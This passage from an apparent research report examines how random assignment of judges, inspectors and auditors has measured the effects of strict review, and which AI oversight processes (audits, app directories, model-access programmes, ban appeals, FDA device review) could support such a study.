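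Shi also checked whether patients suffered when hospitals admitted fewer of them. A 2013 rule stopped the auditors from challenging stays that lasted past two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so admitting them carried a higher risk of an audit. Hospitals became less likely to admit these patients, by up to 25% for those with moderately severe conditions, but the patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This suggests that most of the deterred admissions had been unnecessary, although return visits are a rough measure of health and would miss patients who got worse at home.

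## What random assignment has shown about inspectors, auditors and caseworkers in other fields

Researchers have used random assignment in three ways to gather evidence on the effects of strict review in courts, child-protection agencies, workplaces and factories. In a leniency design, every case is reviewed by a randomly assigned decision-maker. In an inspection lottery, only randomly selected workplaces get an inspection. In an Indian experiment on pollution audits, randomly selected factories could no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

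Only the leniency design compares strict reviewers with lenient ones. If the agent directory ran a lottery instead, the results would show whether review is better than no review, but not how strict reviewers should be.

### Bail judges

The Miami-Dade study relied on 146 bail judges and estimated that release before trial lowers the chance of conviction by 43 percentage points. Chyn and colleagues also estimated that marginal defendants faced 1.0 charges on average, compared with 1.6 for all defendants in the sample, and that 5% were accused of a violent crime, compared with 21%. About 97% of marginal defendants would have been convicted if detained, so the 43-point estimate implies that about 54% would have been convicted if released.

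The likely reason is plea bargaining. Misdemeanour cases took 49 days on average when the defendant was in jail and 152 days when the defendant was free. Someone held on a minor charge may plead guilty rather than wait in jail for an unknown length of time. Strict bail decisions therefore seem to produce convictions partly by pressuring defendants. A developer who can't launch until a dispute with a reviewer is over would face similar pressure to accept the reviewer's findings, even if they were wrong.

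The estimate has weaknesses besides its wide confidence interval. Judges with similar release rates had conviction rates that differed by more than chance would explain, so the joint test rejected the combination of exclusion and monotonicity at the 1% level. Chyn and colleagues therefore relied on weaker, average versions of both conditions. They found no sign that average monotonicity failed, since judges who were lenient overall released more defendants in every group checked, although for violent crimes the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. They couldn't check average exclusion because they had no data on what else the judges did, such as appointing public defenders.

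Their analysis builds on a 2018 study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, which used bail judges in Philadelphia as well as Miami. That study also found that release lowers the chance of conviction, though by less. The World Bank's *Judge leniency IV designs* explains that the researchers controlled for the time of the hearing because arrests for drunk driving are more common in the evenings and at weekends, when particular judges may be on duty.

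Dobbie and co-authors found that pretrial detention had no net effect on future crime. It prevented some offences before trial, but detained defendants committed more afterwards. Mueller-Smith found much the same for incarceration in Texas.

### Foster care

Child-protection investigators decide whether to recommend removing a child from home after a report of abuse or neglect. In Illinois, families were assigned to investigators by rotation, and in a 2007 study Joseph Doyle used the differences in investigators' removal rates to estimate how removal affected children. Children whom some investigators would have recommended removing and others would not tended to do better if they stayed at home, especially the older ones. Those who stayed were less likely to become delinquent or have a baby as a teenager, and they tended to earn more as young adults.

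In 2022, Max Gross and Jason Baron used the random assignment of child welfare investigators in Michigan to study the effects of removing children from their homes. In contrast to the earlier study, they found that removal improved children's school attendance and maths scores and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

Both studies could be right, because "foster care" was not the same treatment in the two states. Most of the Michigan children soon went back to their parents, while placements in Illinois tended to last much longer. The gains in Michigan appeared after the children returned, which suggests that their parents had improved. The studies also measured different outcomes at different ages. The children whose placement depended on which investigator they got may also have differed, since investigators who remove children readily will disagree among themselves about milder cases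 than investigators who rarely do. The conflicting results could also be due to chance, as Doyle's estimates were imprecise and he urged caution about their size.

The same thing could happen with AI products. Suppose a required fix halves a product's existing risk but introduces a fault that causes an incident in 1% of products.

| Risk of the marginal products without a fix | Risk with a fix | Estimated effect |
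|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| 2% | 2% | None |
| 1% | 1.5% | +0.5 points |

A directory whose reviewers disagree about fairly dangerous products would find that fixes work. Another directory, whose reviewers all fix those products and disagree only about safer ones, would find that the same fix does harm. Each finding would be correct for the products that directory's reviewers disagree about, but neither directory could use the other's finding to decide what to do.

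### Strict and lenient regulators

Leniency studies of product or safety regulators seem to be rare. The nearest match is *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), which studied state-chartered banks in the United States. State and federal supervisors take turns supervising these banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so the study could compare how the two treat the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered safety ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. According to the published version, state supervisors partly undid this by raising ratings more often.

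While federal supervisors were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital relative to their risks. Bad loans may have increased because tough supervisors made banks admit that loans had gone bad, rather than because strict supervision did damage. The same detection bias could affect AI incident reports.

Bank failures are harder to hide, and states with more lenient supervisors had more of them. That comparison is weaker, because nobody assigned banks to states at random, and lenient states may differ in many other ways. The rotation can't show whether leniency causes failures either, because a bank can take years to fail, and by then both supervisors have had several turns. An AI directory that rotated reviewers on the same product would have the same problem, since each reviewer would inherit the effects of the previous one's decisions.

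#### Workplace inspectors

A 2012 study by the research organisation RAND looked at whether it matters which inspector from Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, visits a workplace. Inspectors who respond to a complaint can look only at the problem reported or examine the whole workplace. Among 144 inspectors who had each handled at least 20 safety complaints, the tenth who examined the whole workplace least often did so in 2% of cases or fewer, while the tenth who did so most often did it in at least 73%.

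Despite these differences, the inspector's identity explained only about 3% of the variation in how injury rates changed after a visit. Between 14 and 21 inspectors appeared unusually effective or ineffective, compared with about 7 expected by chance. RAND concluded that the real outliers have little effect on the programme as a whole.

The 3% is a poor guide to how much inspectors matter. Some of it is chance, because many inspectors had few cases. But a large effect can also explain only a small share of the variation. In the agent directory, the strict reviewer's products have a sixth fewer incidents, yet differences between reviewers explain only 0.05% of the variation in incidents, because almost all of it comes from which individual products happen to fail.

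RAND also tested whether particular inspector habits, such as usually finding at least one violation or citing a wide range of rules, led to larger falls in injuries. None did, although more experienced inspectors got better results. This is weak evidence against strictness, because the agency didn't assign inspectors at random and the researchers had to drop more than half of the firms for lack of matching employment data.

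Earlier studies of federal inspections give a different impression. Their most consistent finding, according to RAND, was that injuries fell only when the inspection ended in a fine. In a 1999 dissertation, inspectors who cited more violations prevented more injuries, except that those who cited the most did worse. That would fit the idea that inspectors can be too strict. But workplaces that get fines differ from those that don't, and the toughest inspectors may also visit different kinds of workplaces. If the agencies had assigned inspectors at random, a leniency design could have separated the effect of strictness from these differences.

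#### Restaurants and driving tests

Strictness can depend on how well the reviewer knows the case. Jin and Lee found that a new restaurant inspector reports 13% to 18% more violations than an inspector returning for a second visit, probably because the new one pays more attention. A researcher studying the agent directory should therefore record whether a reviewer has seen the product before. Otherwise, a reviewer who gets many repeat submissions could look lenient only because they already know the products.

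Better tools can also change how much inspectors find. In a separate study, Jin and Lee found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after they began using handheld computers. Restaurants also had fewer outbreaks of food poisoning where inspectors used the devices, but the devices weren't randomly assigned, so other differences might explain this.

Driving tests seem ideal for a leniency design because examiners make a safety decision and accident records could show what happened next. In *Identity and Bias*, Bar and Zussman (2017) studied bias rather than accidents, using all driving tests in Israel from 2006 to 2015, where testers were assigned effectively at random. Students were 15% more likely to pass with a tester of their own ethnicity, Arab or Jewish, and 11% less likely to pass with one of their own gender.

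These results would complicate a study of accidents. If an Arab and a Jewish tester are otherwise alike, the Arab tester is more lenient with Arab students and stricter with Jewish students, so monotonicity fails. Product reviewers who are more lenient with their former employers would cause the same problem.

#### Drug factories and medical devices

Some other research on safety regulators shows how badly plain comparisons can mislead, though it doesn't compare individual reviewers. The US Government Accountability Office found that drug factories tended to develop shortages soon after receiving the worst inspection results, perhaps because the required corrections disrupted production. Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois business school, describes a study that re-examined the question using an instrumental variable and 20 years of inspection data. It found that factories with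 a middling result were 77.2% less likely to have shortages, and those with the worst result were 96.4% less likely.

These effects are remarkably large, and the estimates are valid only if the instrument has no other influence on shortages. A shortage is also a supply failure, not an injury. Still, the simple comparison and the more careful one give opposite results.

Removing a review can be harmless if something else takes its place. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Serious adverse events did not rise, and they fell for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced greater legal liability. Rogers suggests that liability and technical standards replaced review before sale. The result may not apply to a new kind of AI agent, which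 may have neither settled standards nor clear liability.

### Inspection by lottery

Without random assignment, comparisons of workplace inspections are confounded in the same way as comparisons of AI reviews. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (2026) covers 17 publications from Europe and 14 from North America, and notes that inspectors typically give priority to high-risk workplaces. This can make inspections look less effective than they are. The bias is reversed when an accident prompts the visit. Injury rates usually fall back after a spike, so the inspection may get credit for a decline that would have happened anyway.

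Cal/OSHA avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the average cost of an injury fell by about 18%, so inspections may have been especially good at preventing serious injuries.

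The study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than employers' injury logs, because an inspection doesn't change the incentive to file a claim. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries don't (detection bias). Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor records.

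The study provides slightly weaker evidence than a true experiment. According to the Department of Labor's review, the pool from which Cal/OSHA drew the inspected firms was unknown, so the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) has a cleaner comparison because it used a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that allocated some inspections at random.

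| | California | Federal programme |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | Single-site firms in dangerous industries | Sites with injury rates two to four times the US average |
| Comparison group | Similar firms that the researchers chose | Sites that the lottery did not pick |
| Effect of an inspection | 9.4% fewer injuries | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
| Main weakness | Unknown original pool | 24% of the comparison group had an inspection later |

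The last weakness can be corrected. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, the lottery decided which sites OSHA inspected in a given year. Later inspections of the comparison group make the two groups more alike, so a plain comparison understates the effect. If every site that the lottery picked was inspected and 24% of the others were too, the researcher would divide the difference in injuries by 0.76, the difference in inspection rates. A leniency design uses the same calculation, with the reviewer in place of the lottery.

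The 9% reduction amounts to 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

The California study found no clear sign that inspections harmed businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the effect on employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, which rules out large job losses. The interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a substantial loss of sales remains possible.

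Levine also gave an example of how misleading the results of voluntary safety schemes can be without a lottery. Workplaces in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have far fewer injuries than others in their industries, but they need a low injury rate to join and stay in. If 100 average firms adopted the programs' methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those firms could join, so members would appear to have improved. A voluntary certificate limited to AI developers with few incidents would look effective for the same reason.

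#### How long the improvement lasts

The California injury reductions lasted for at least five years, but an inspection can have a brief effect. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) compared American nursing homes' daily records around their annual inspections. On the peak day, nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total and nurse assistants 6.6 more. Homes admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, which left more staff for each remaining patient. Staffing returned to normal or slightly below on the day after the inspection ended.

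The contrast is probably because some improvements are hard to reverse, while others need continued spending. A guard on a machine stays in place after the inspector leaves, but extra nurses have to be paid every day. A safety fix in an agent's code may last like the guard, while a developer that promises to have staff watch the agent's logs may have to keep paying for them, as with the nurses.

The inspection ratings still helped to rank the homes, even though inspectors saw all of them at their best. Patients who went to homes with above-average ratings had a death rate within 90 days that was 0.8 percentage points lower, after allowing for how patients choose homes. Ratings predicted deaths better where homes had added fewer staff for the visit.

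Chen and Dillender followed 14 types of citations for poor care and found lasting improvements after some of them, but little effect where the criteria were vague and the fines small. For AI review, this suggests that recording only whether a reviewer "required a fix" may hide important differences, because a precise requirement with a penalty would count the same as a loosely worded request.

#### More inspections in Gujarat

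More inspections don't always help much. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and co-authors worked with the pollution regulator to inspect some factories more often. The regulator had to choose these factories at random. The researchers reported in 2018 that the extra visits improved compliance only slightly.

The researchers attributed this to the regulator already knowing where to look. When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they found more of the extreme polluters, which were also the most likely to face serious penalties. The random visits mostly reached factories with smaller violations, so the inspections were less useful, although random selection allowed the researchers to measure the effect.

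Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces expected to have the most injuries could have prevented nearly as many. An AI regulator with few inspectors might therefore gain more from choosing carefully which products to review than from making every review stricter. It could still assign a small share of inspections by lottery to find out whether inspections work.

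### Who picks and pays the auditor

Gujarat also requires heavily polluting factories to get audits from private firms. A factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution risks losing the client. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and co-authors put a random group of factories under different rules. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. Later, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

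Under the ordinary rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was above it. The new rules made their reports much more truthful, and they falsely passed far fewer factories. The factories then reduced their pollution.

Duflo and co-authors compared two sets of rules rather than strict and lenient auditors, so this experiment isn't a leniency design, although it included random assignment of auditors. The reform assigned auditors at random because this stopped factories from rewarding a friendly auditor with next year's contract. The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much random assignment would achieve if factories still paid the auditors.

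The earlier formula for a reviewer's cut-off shows how strongly such incentives can act. It gave a cut-off of 10% for a reviewer who minds a missed danger nine times as much as a needless fix. Suppose every required fix also upsets a paying client, and the reviewer minds this four times as much as a needless fix. The cost of a needless fix rises from 1 to 5, and requiring a justified fix now has a cost of 4, so c becomes −4:

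cut-off = 5 / (9 + 5 − 4) = 50%

The reviewer cares as much about safety as before but now passes products with a 40% chance of being dangerous. The auditors in Gujarat went further and wrote down false readings.

### What carries over to AI review

Judging by studies in other fields, measuring AI reviewers' strictness looks feasible. In a Norwegian study described in the World Bank article, a generous judge allowed 22% of appeals for disability benefits, while a strict judge allowed 9%. If two of the directory's reviewers each reviewed 1,000 products and their fix rates differed by 10 points, the gap would be about 4.5 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

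Measuring how that strictness affects incidents would take far more data. According to the World Bank article, differences in leniency typically change the chance of treatment by only 5 to 10 percentage points, which is why many of these studies use tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. If the directory's reviewers were 10 points apart instead of 20, the directory would need about 65,000 products instead of 16,300.

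The 9% reduction in workplace injuries doesn't predict the size or direction of AI safety review's effect on incidents. Workplace inspectors enforce written rules about familiar hazards, many of which have known remedies, while AI reviewers often have to guess which fix will work. The foster care studies also show that even two versions of the same intervention can have opposite effects, so a study of required fixes would provide little evidence about the effects of rejections or delays.

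AI developers often have some power over their auditors, as factories did in Gujarat. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of one of METR's reviews, for example, and the Illinois law will have large developers commission their own audits. If every auditor passes nearly everything to keep its clients, their fix rates will hardly differ, and a leniency design will have almost nothing to compare. Changing who picks and pays the auditors might then prevent more incidents than telling them to use a lower cut-off. To test this, a regulator would have to randomise the hiring rules across developers, as Duflo and co-authors did across factories.

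## Which AI review processes could support the method

A researcher who wants to run a leniency design on AI review needs a process with five features:

1. Many comparable cases. The agent directory needed about 16,300 products to detect a 5-point effect.
2. Several reviewers who each decide cases on their own judgement. If one committee decides everything, it has no stricter or more lenient colleague for comparison.
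3. Random assignment, or a rotation that neither reviewers nor developers can steer.
4. A record of who reviewed each case and what that person imposed, including cases that ended in rejection.
5. Later incidents that the researcher can link to each case, counted the same way for every reviewer.

The US patent office comes close to having all five, although nobody there set out to run an experiment.

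An organisation could start assigning reviewers to cases at random within weeks, and it could add the reviewer's name to each file with almost no extra work. But it can't create thousands of extra cases, so a researcher should check the number of cases first.

### Releases of frontier models

Release decisions are the worst fit for the method, although they get the most public attention. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and a board committee all take part in the same decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves the decision to a corporate governance body, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has generally given the final say to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.

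Each company therefore has only one level of strictness at a time. Because each company reviews only its own models, comparing a strict company with a lenient one could not separate the effect of the review from the effects of other differences between the companies.

Government testing would also provide too few releases to study. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released four models a year, collecting 50 releases would take two and a half years, and the earlier calculation showed that 50 are too few to detect even the largest possible effect.

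Because of the deadline, models that arrived when CAISI was busy would more often go on sale before it had finished testing them, so a researcher could compare releases from busy and quiet months. This would measure the effect of completing an evaluation rather than the effect of making it stricter. The comparison would also fail if developers timed their riskiest releases for busy months, and there would still be very few releases to compare.

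Some bills in Congress would give the government a veto over the release of AI models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe this as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A veto would make the treatment much clearer, because every model would be either approved or not. But if the same officials ruled on every model, there would still be no other reviewers to compare them with.

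### Audits that developers commission

Outside auditors look more promising because they are separate organisations and could differ a lot in strictness. But developers usually choose their own auditors.

The newest scheme is voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company hires its own auditors, and the agreement sets no date for them to finish their work.

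The FRONTIER Act would make outside checks compulsory. The July version, H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets two levels of checks based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to retain an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's practices control catastrophic risk well enough.

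Under the bill, a developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Organisations that want a verifier's licence must show that they are independent of the AI industry. But the bill's rules on licensing and verification don't assign verifiers to developers or require developers to change verifiers after a set number of years. A developer that disliked a strict report could apparently hire someone else for the next one.

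A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended sufficient fixes that the developer didn't make. This encourages verifiers to recommend more fixes, but the need to keep clients discourages it. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, or whether verifiers would differ enough in strictness to compare.

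Verifiers would probably differ in what they look for. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own tests and methods, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about what the key risks are. One verifier might concentrate on biological weapons and another on hacking. They would then rank developers differently, as in the example of the privacy lawyer and the security specialist, and monotonicity would fail.

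The bill's record-keeping, however, is close to what a researcher would want. A verifier must report at least every six months, list the failures it found and recommend corrective actions. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them, and the verifier has seven days after that to give an opinion on whether the response is enough. The government receives the names of the verifier and the person who led the assessment. A researcher with access to these records could count how many recommendations each developer carried out. Access would be difficult, though, because the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests and the public versions may leave out trade secrets and security details.

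There would also be very few assignments. Suppose six companies qualified and each kept the same verifier for five years. They would produce at least 60 reports, but each company's reports would all come from one verifier. Even if a regulator had assigned the verifiers at random, the researcher would have six random assignments rather than 60.

The bill would also let the government order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If a different verifier did the work, comparing such pairs of reports would show how often verifiers disagree about the same company, much as panel votes did for judges. The June draft that preceded the bill offered a similar opportunity because it would have had every large developer retain "one or more" licensed verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

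#### Where the proposals stand

The July bill has not become law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August for a September committee session to amend the bill and add rules on containing models. By early December, Rep. Lori Trahan had a revised version. Hashim and colleagues write that Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, is not formally attached to it. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers, but unlike the July text, it wouldn't override stronger state laws.

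The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the announcement didn't explain who would choose the reviewers. Hashim and colleagues report that, under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

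Because the government would supply these evaluators, it could rotate them among companies on a fixed schedule, as US state and federal supervisors take turns examining banks. Developers could then no longer choose their reviewers. But the evaluators would still have only a handful of companies to test, and if they worked in teams, a researcher would have trouble separating one evaluator's strictness from another's.

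Some states have moved ahead of Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. A July bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would add yearly outside verification to New York's law. Until 2029 a developer could hire a verifier "of their choosing", provided neither had a financial stake in the other. After that it would have to hire a state-accredited verifier. The state could impose further requirements to protect verifiers' independence, and this power might be broad enough to limit how long a verifier could serve the same client. The bill doesn't mention assigning or rotating verifiers.

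| Scheme | Who does the checking | Who picks the reviewer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House agreement | External auditor | Developer | Voluntary, hiring due by 31 December |
| Illinois law | Outside auditor | Developer | Enacted, audits required from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Developer | Not passed; a revised version exists |
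| MONITOR Act | Independent verifier | Unconfirmed | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Probably the government | Discussion draft |
| New York A. 11636 | Verifier, state-accredited from 2029 | Developer | Proposed in July |

### What developers' choice does to the estimate

A leniency design can be less accurate than the plain comparison if developers choose their reviewers. Suppose 200 developers each hire one of two audit firms, and neither firm's required fixes prevent any incidents. The chance of an incident is 4% for careful developers and 8% for careless ones. Careful developers tend to hire the strict firm because they expect to do well and want to benefit from its reputation.

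| | Strict firm | Lenient firm |
|---|---|---|
| Careful clients | 75 | 25 |
| Careless clients | 25 | 75 |
| Clients that must make a fix | 60% | 40% |
| Expected incident rate | 5% | 7% |

The usual ratio is (5% − 7%) / (60% − 40%), or −10 percentage points, so useless fixes appear to prevent one incident for every ten required.

If each firm requires fixes from its careful and careless clients equally often, the incident rate across both firms is 5.8% among developers that had to make a fix and 6.2% among those that didn't, a difference of 0.4 points. The ratio is much further off because it attributes the whole difference between the firms' clients to the 20-point difference in their fix rates.

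The error can also go the other way. A developer recovering from a scandal might hire the toughest auditor it can find to win back its customers. If that were the usual pattern, the strict firm would have the careless clients, and the same useless fixes would appear to raise the incident rate by 10 points.

Licensing auditors or making developers switch every few years wouldn't remove this bias if developers still chose their auditors. Comparing the same developer's incidents under different auditors would control for permanent differences between developers. But a developer may switch because it has just received a harsh report or is about to launch something riskier, and either could affect its later incidents.

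Adjusting for size, past incidents and other recorded factors would still leave unrecorded differences, as it does in the plain comparison. The regulator in Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning pollution auditors itself.

### App and connector directories

Less prominent kinds of review have far more cases. The invented agent directory has real counterparts. OpenAI reviews apps that developers submit for use inside ChatGPT, and Anthropic reviews connectors, which link Claude to outside services.

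Apple's App Store gives an idea of how large such a directory can become. Apple said its reviewers handled nearly 6.9 million submissions in 2023 and rejected more than 1.7 million, or about a quarter. An AI directory with 1% of that volume would receive 69,000 submissions a year. If its reviewers differed as much as those in the earlier example, it would need about 28,000 reviews to detect a fix that halves a 10% rate of rule violations, and it would have them in about five months.

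Rejection by an app store often works like a required fix, because the developer can correct the problem and resubmit the app. App stores are therefore one of the few places where a researcher could study required fixes rather than outright refusals.

Frequent updates make it hard to trace an incident to one reviewer. Suppose an app gets a new version every two weeks and each version goes to a different reviewer. If the app leaks customers' addresses in June, the fault might have entered in March and passed six reviewers since. Counting only the incidents between one version and the next doesn't solve this, because a strict reviewer who delays the next version leaves the old one in use for longer. It would be better to study only new apps, follow each for a fixed period and treat later reviews as part of what follows the first. If later reviewers are also assigned at random, they will be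 equally strict on average for apps whose first reviewer was strict and apps whose first reviewer was lenient.

A directory may also give similar apps to the same specialist. If one person reviews every payment app, those apps have no comparison group and the researcher has to leave them out. Software may reject the most obvious violations before a person sees them. This doesn't harm the comparison if the software treats all submissions alike and runs before anyone assigns a reviewer.

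### Access to restricted models

Developers also decide who may use their most dangerous models. Anthropic takes applications for Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for people who do security work. The treatment here is refusing access, so the method would estimate the misuse rate among applicants whom only a lenient reviewer would approve.

Outcomes are easier to trace in these programmes, because the company knows who each approved applicant is and can monitor what they do with the model. But the programmes may involve little individual judgement. If approval depends only on a valid identity document and a registered company, every reviewer will reach the same decision. If staff discuss difficult applications together, there will be no individual decisions on the cases where they would have disagreed.

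Serious misuse by vetted organisations should also be very rare. If one reviewer approves 60% of applications, another approves 40%, and 1 in 1,000 approved applicants misuses the model, a researcher would need about 390,000 applications to detect the difference in misuse. Studying a more common outcome, such as requests that break the programme's terms, would take far fewer applications, but a security team might break a minor term without endangering anyone.

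As with other rejections, the company's logs would miss any misuse by refused applicants who turned to another model.

### Medical devices and prescriptions

Regulators of medical AI keep better public records than AI developers do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. Most went through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer argues that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. FDA staff can pause a review to ask for more evidence, and the effect of these requests would be a natural thing to study.

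The FDA's databases of injury reports and recalls usually give a device's clearance number, so a researcher could link outcomes to cases without the manufacturer's help. The decisions are harder to study because the public letter that clears a device usually has a manager's signature rather than the name of the person who did most of the review, and the FDA doesn't normally publish applications that fail. A researcher would need the agency's internal files and would also have to find out how each team divides its work, perhaps through interviews like those Lemley and Sampat held at the patent office.

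The main obstacle is again the number of cases. Suppose 6% of devices would be recalled if nobody asked for more evidence, and asking for it halves that risk. If reviewer strictness has a standard deviation of 0.1, the study would need about 49,000 devices. The FDA clears only about 3,000 devices of all kinds through this route each year, so a study that included all of them would take about 16 years.

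Utah is testing a much faster kind of medical review. In January 2026 the state began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew common prescriptions, with physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. A physician's decision to change or block a renewal counts as the treatment being studied, and medical records would show what happened to the patient afterwards.

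Two hundred and fifty renewals per class are far too few to compare physicians. The cut-off does allow a comparison of patients just before and just after number 250, who should be much alike apart from the physician's check. This would test whether checking helps, but not whether strict physicians help more than lenient ones. Even then, a few dozen patients on each side of the cut-off would probably show no difference, because renewals rarely cause serious harm.

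### The closest match

The remaining candidate is account enforcement. Automated systems probably start most bans, and if the software treats every account alike, researchers have no reviewers to compare. But customers can appeal bans they think are mistaken, and if staff decide those appeals, researchers could compare the staff members who review them. Anthropic has reported tens of thousands of appeals in a six-month period.

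The table compares appeals with the other processes. "Unconfirmed" means that a researcher would have to get the answer from the organisation.

| Process | Many comparable cases | Reviewers decide separately | Random or rotating assignment | Recorded decision | Linked outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier releases | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Commissioned audits | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
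| App and connector directories | Probably | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | Partly |
| Restricted-model access | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | Yes, for approved applicants |
| Appeals against bans | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | Yes, for restored accounts |
| AI medical devices (FDA) | No | Partly | Unconfirmed | Yes, but partly unpublished | Yes, for cleared devices |
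| Utah prescription checks | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | Yes |

No published study appears to have used a leniency design on any of these processes. Account appeals are the best candidate. If staff take the next appeal from a queue, assignment is already close to random among appeals of the same type that arrive on the same day. The exclusion assumption is also more plausible than in most AI review, because a reviewer who only reads a file and decides whether to restore an account has little chance to advise the customer. The main exception would be a reviewer who puts restored accounts on a watch list, since closer monitoring would uncover more violations.

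A study of appeals wouldn't need an enormous sample either. Suppose lenient reviewers restore 5% of accounts, strict ones restore 2%, and a fifth of restored accounts break the rules again within a year. By the earlier formula, the study would need only about 6,100 appeals, even though the restoration rates differ by just 3 percentage points, because accounts that stay closed can't break the rules and so add almost no noise. The study would actually need noticeably more appeals, since the formula treats each reviewer's strictness as known. With 20 reviewers and about 300 appeals each, the expected first-stage F would be only about 3, so the researcher should use UJIVE rather than two-stage least squares.

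The method would measure the violation rate among accounts that only lenient reviewers restore. The result would apply only to banned users who appeal, and they may be more likely to be innocent, or just more persistent, than those who don't.

Serious harm would again be too rare to measure in a reasonable time. If 1 in 1,000 restored accounts later caused serious harm, the study would need about 1.2 million appeals. At 50,000 appeals every six months, collecting them would take 12 years, and the models and rules would change many times before then.

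Appeals also can't show whether required fixes work, because the reviewer only opens or closes an account. A directory of apps or connectors would suit that question better, because a product can stay in use after its developer makes the fix. The directory's operator would first have to confirm that new apps are assigned at random to several reviewers who each decide alone, and that incidents are logged the same way regardless of who reviewed the app.

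## Randomising strictness on purpose, with human and AI reviewers

An organisation that runs reviews can build randomness into the process rather than rely on its queue being random already. The table lists five ways to do this in the agent directory, starting with the least intrusive.

| What chance decides | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Which reviewer gets each product | Effect of a fix on marginal products, if exclusion and monotonicity hold |
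| Which products get a second opinion that doesn't count | How often reviewers disagree, and in which direction |
| How many hours of red-teaming a product gets | Effect of the extra hours, by any route |
| Whether a borderline product gets a fix | Effect of a fix on products that reviewers call borderline |
| Which announced rules apply to a group of products | Effect of a stricter policy, including deterrence |

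### Random draws and second opinions

The simplest step is to have a computer pick each reviewer at random, then log the assignment, the decision and everything the reviewer asks for. The usual objection is that products should go to reviewers who understand them.

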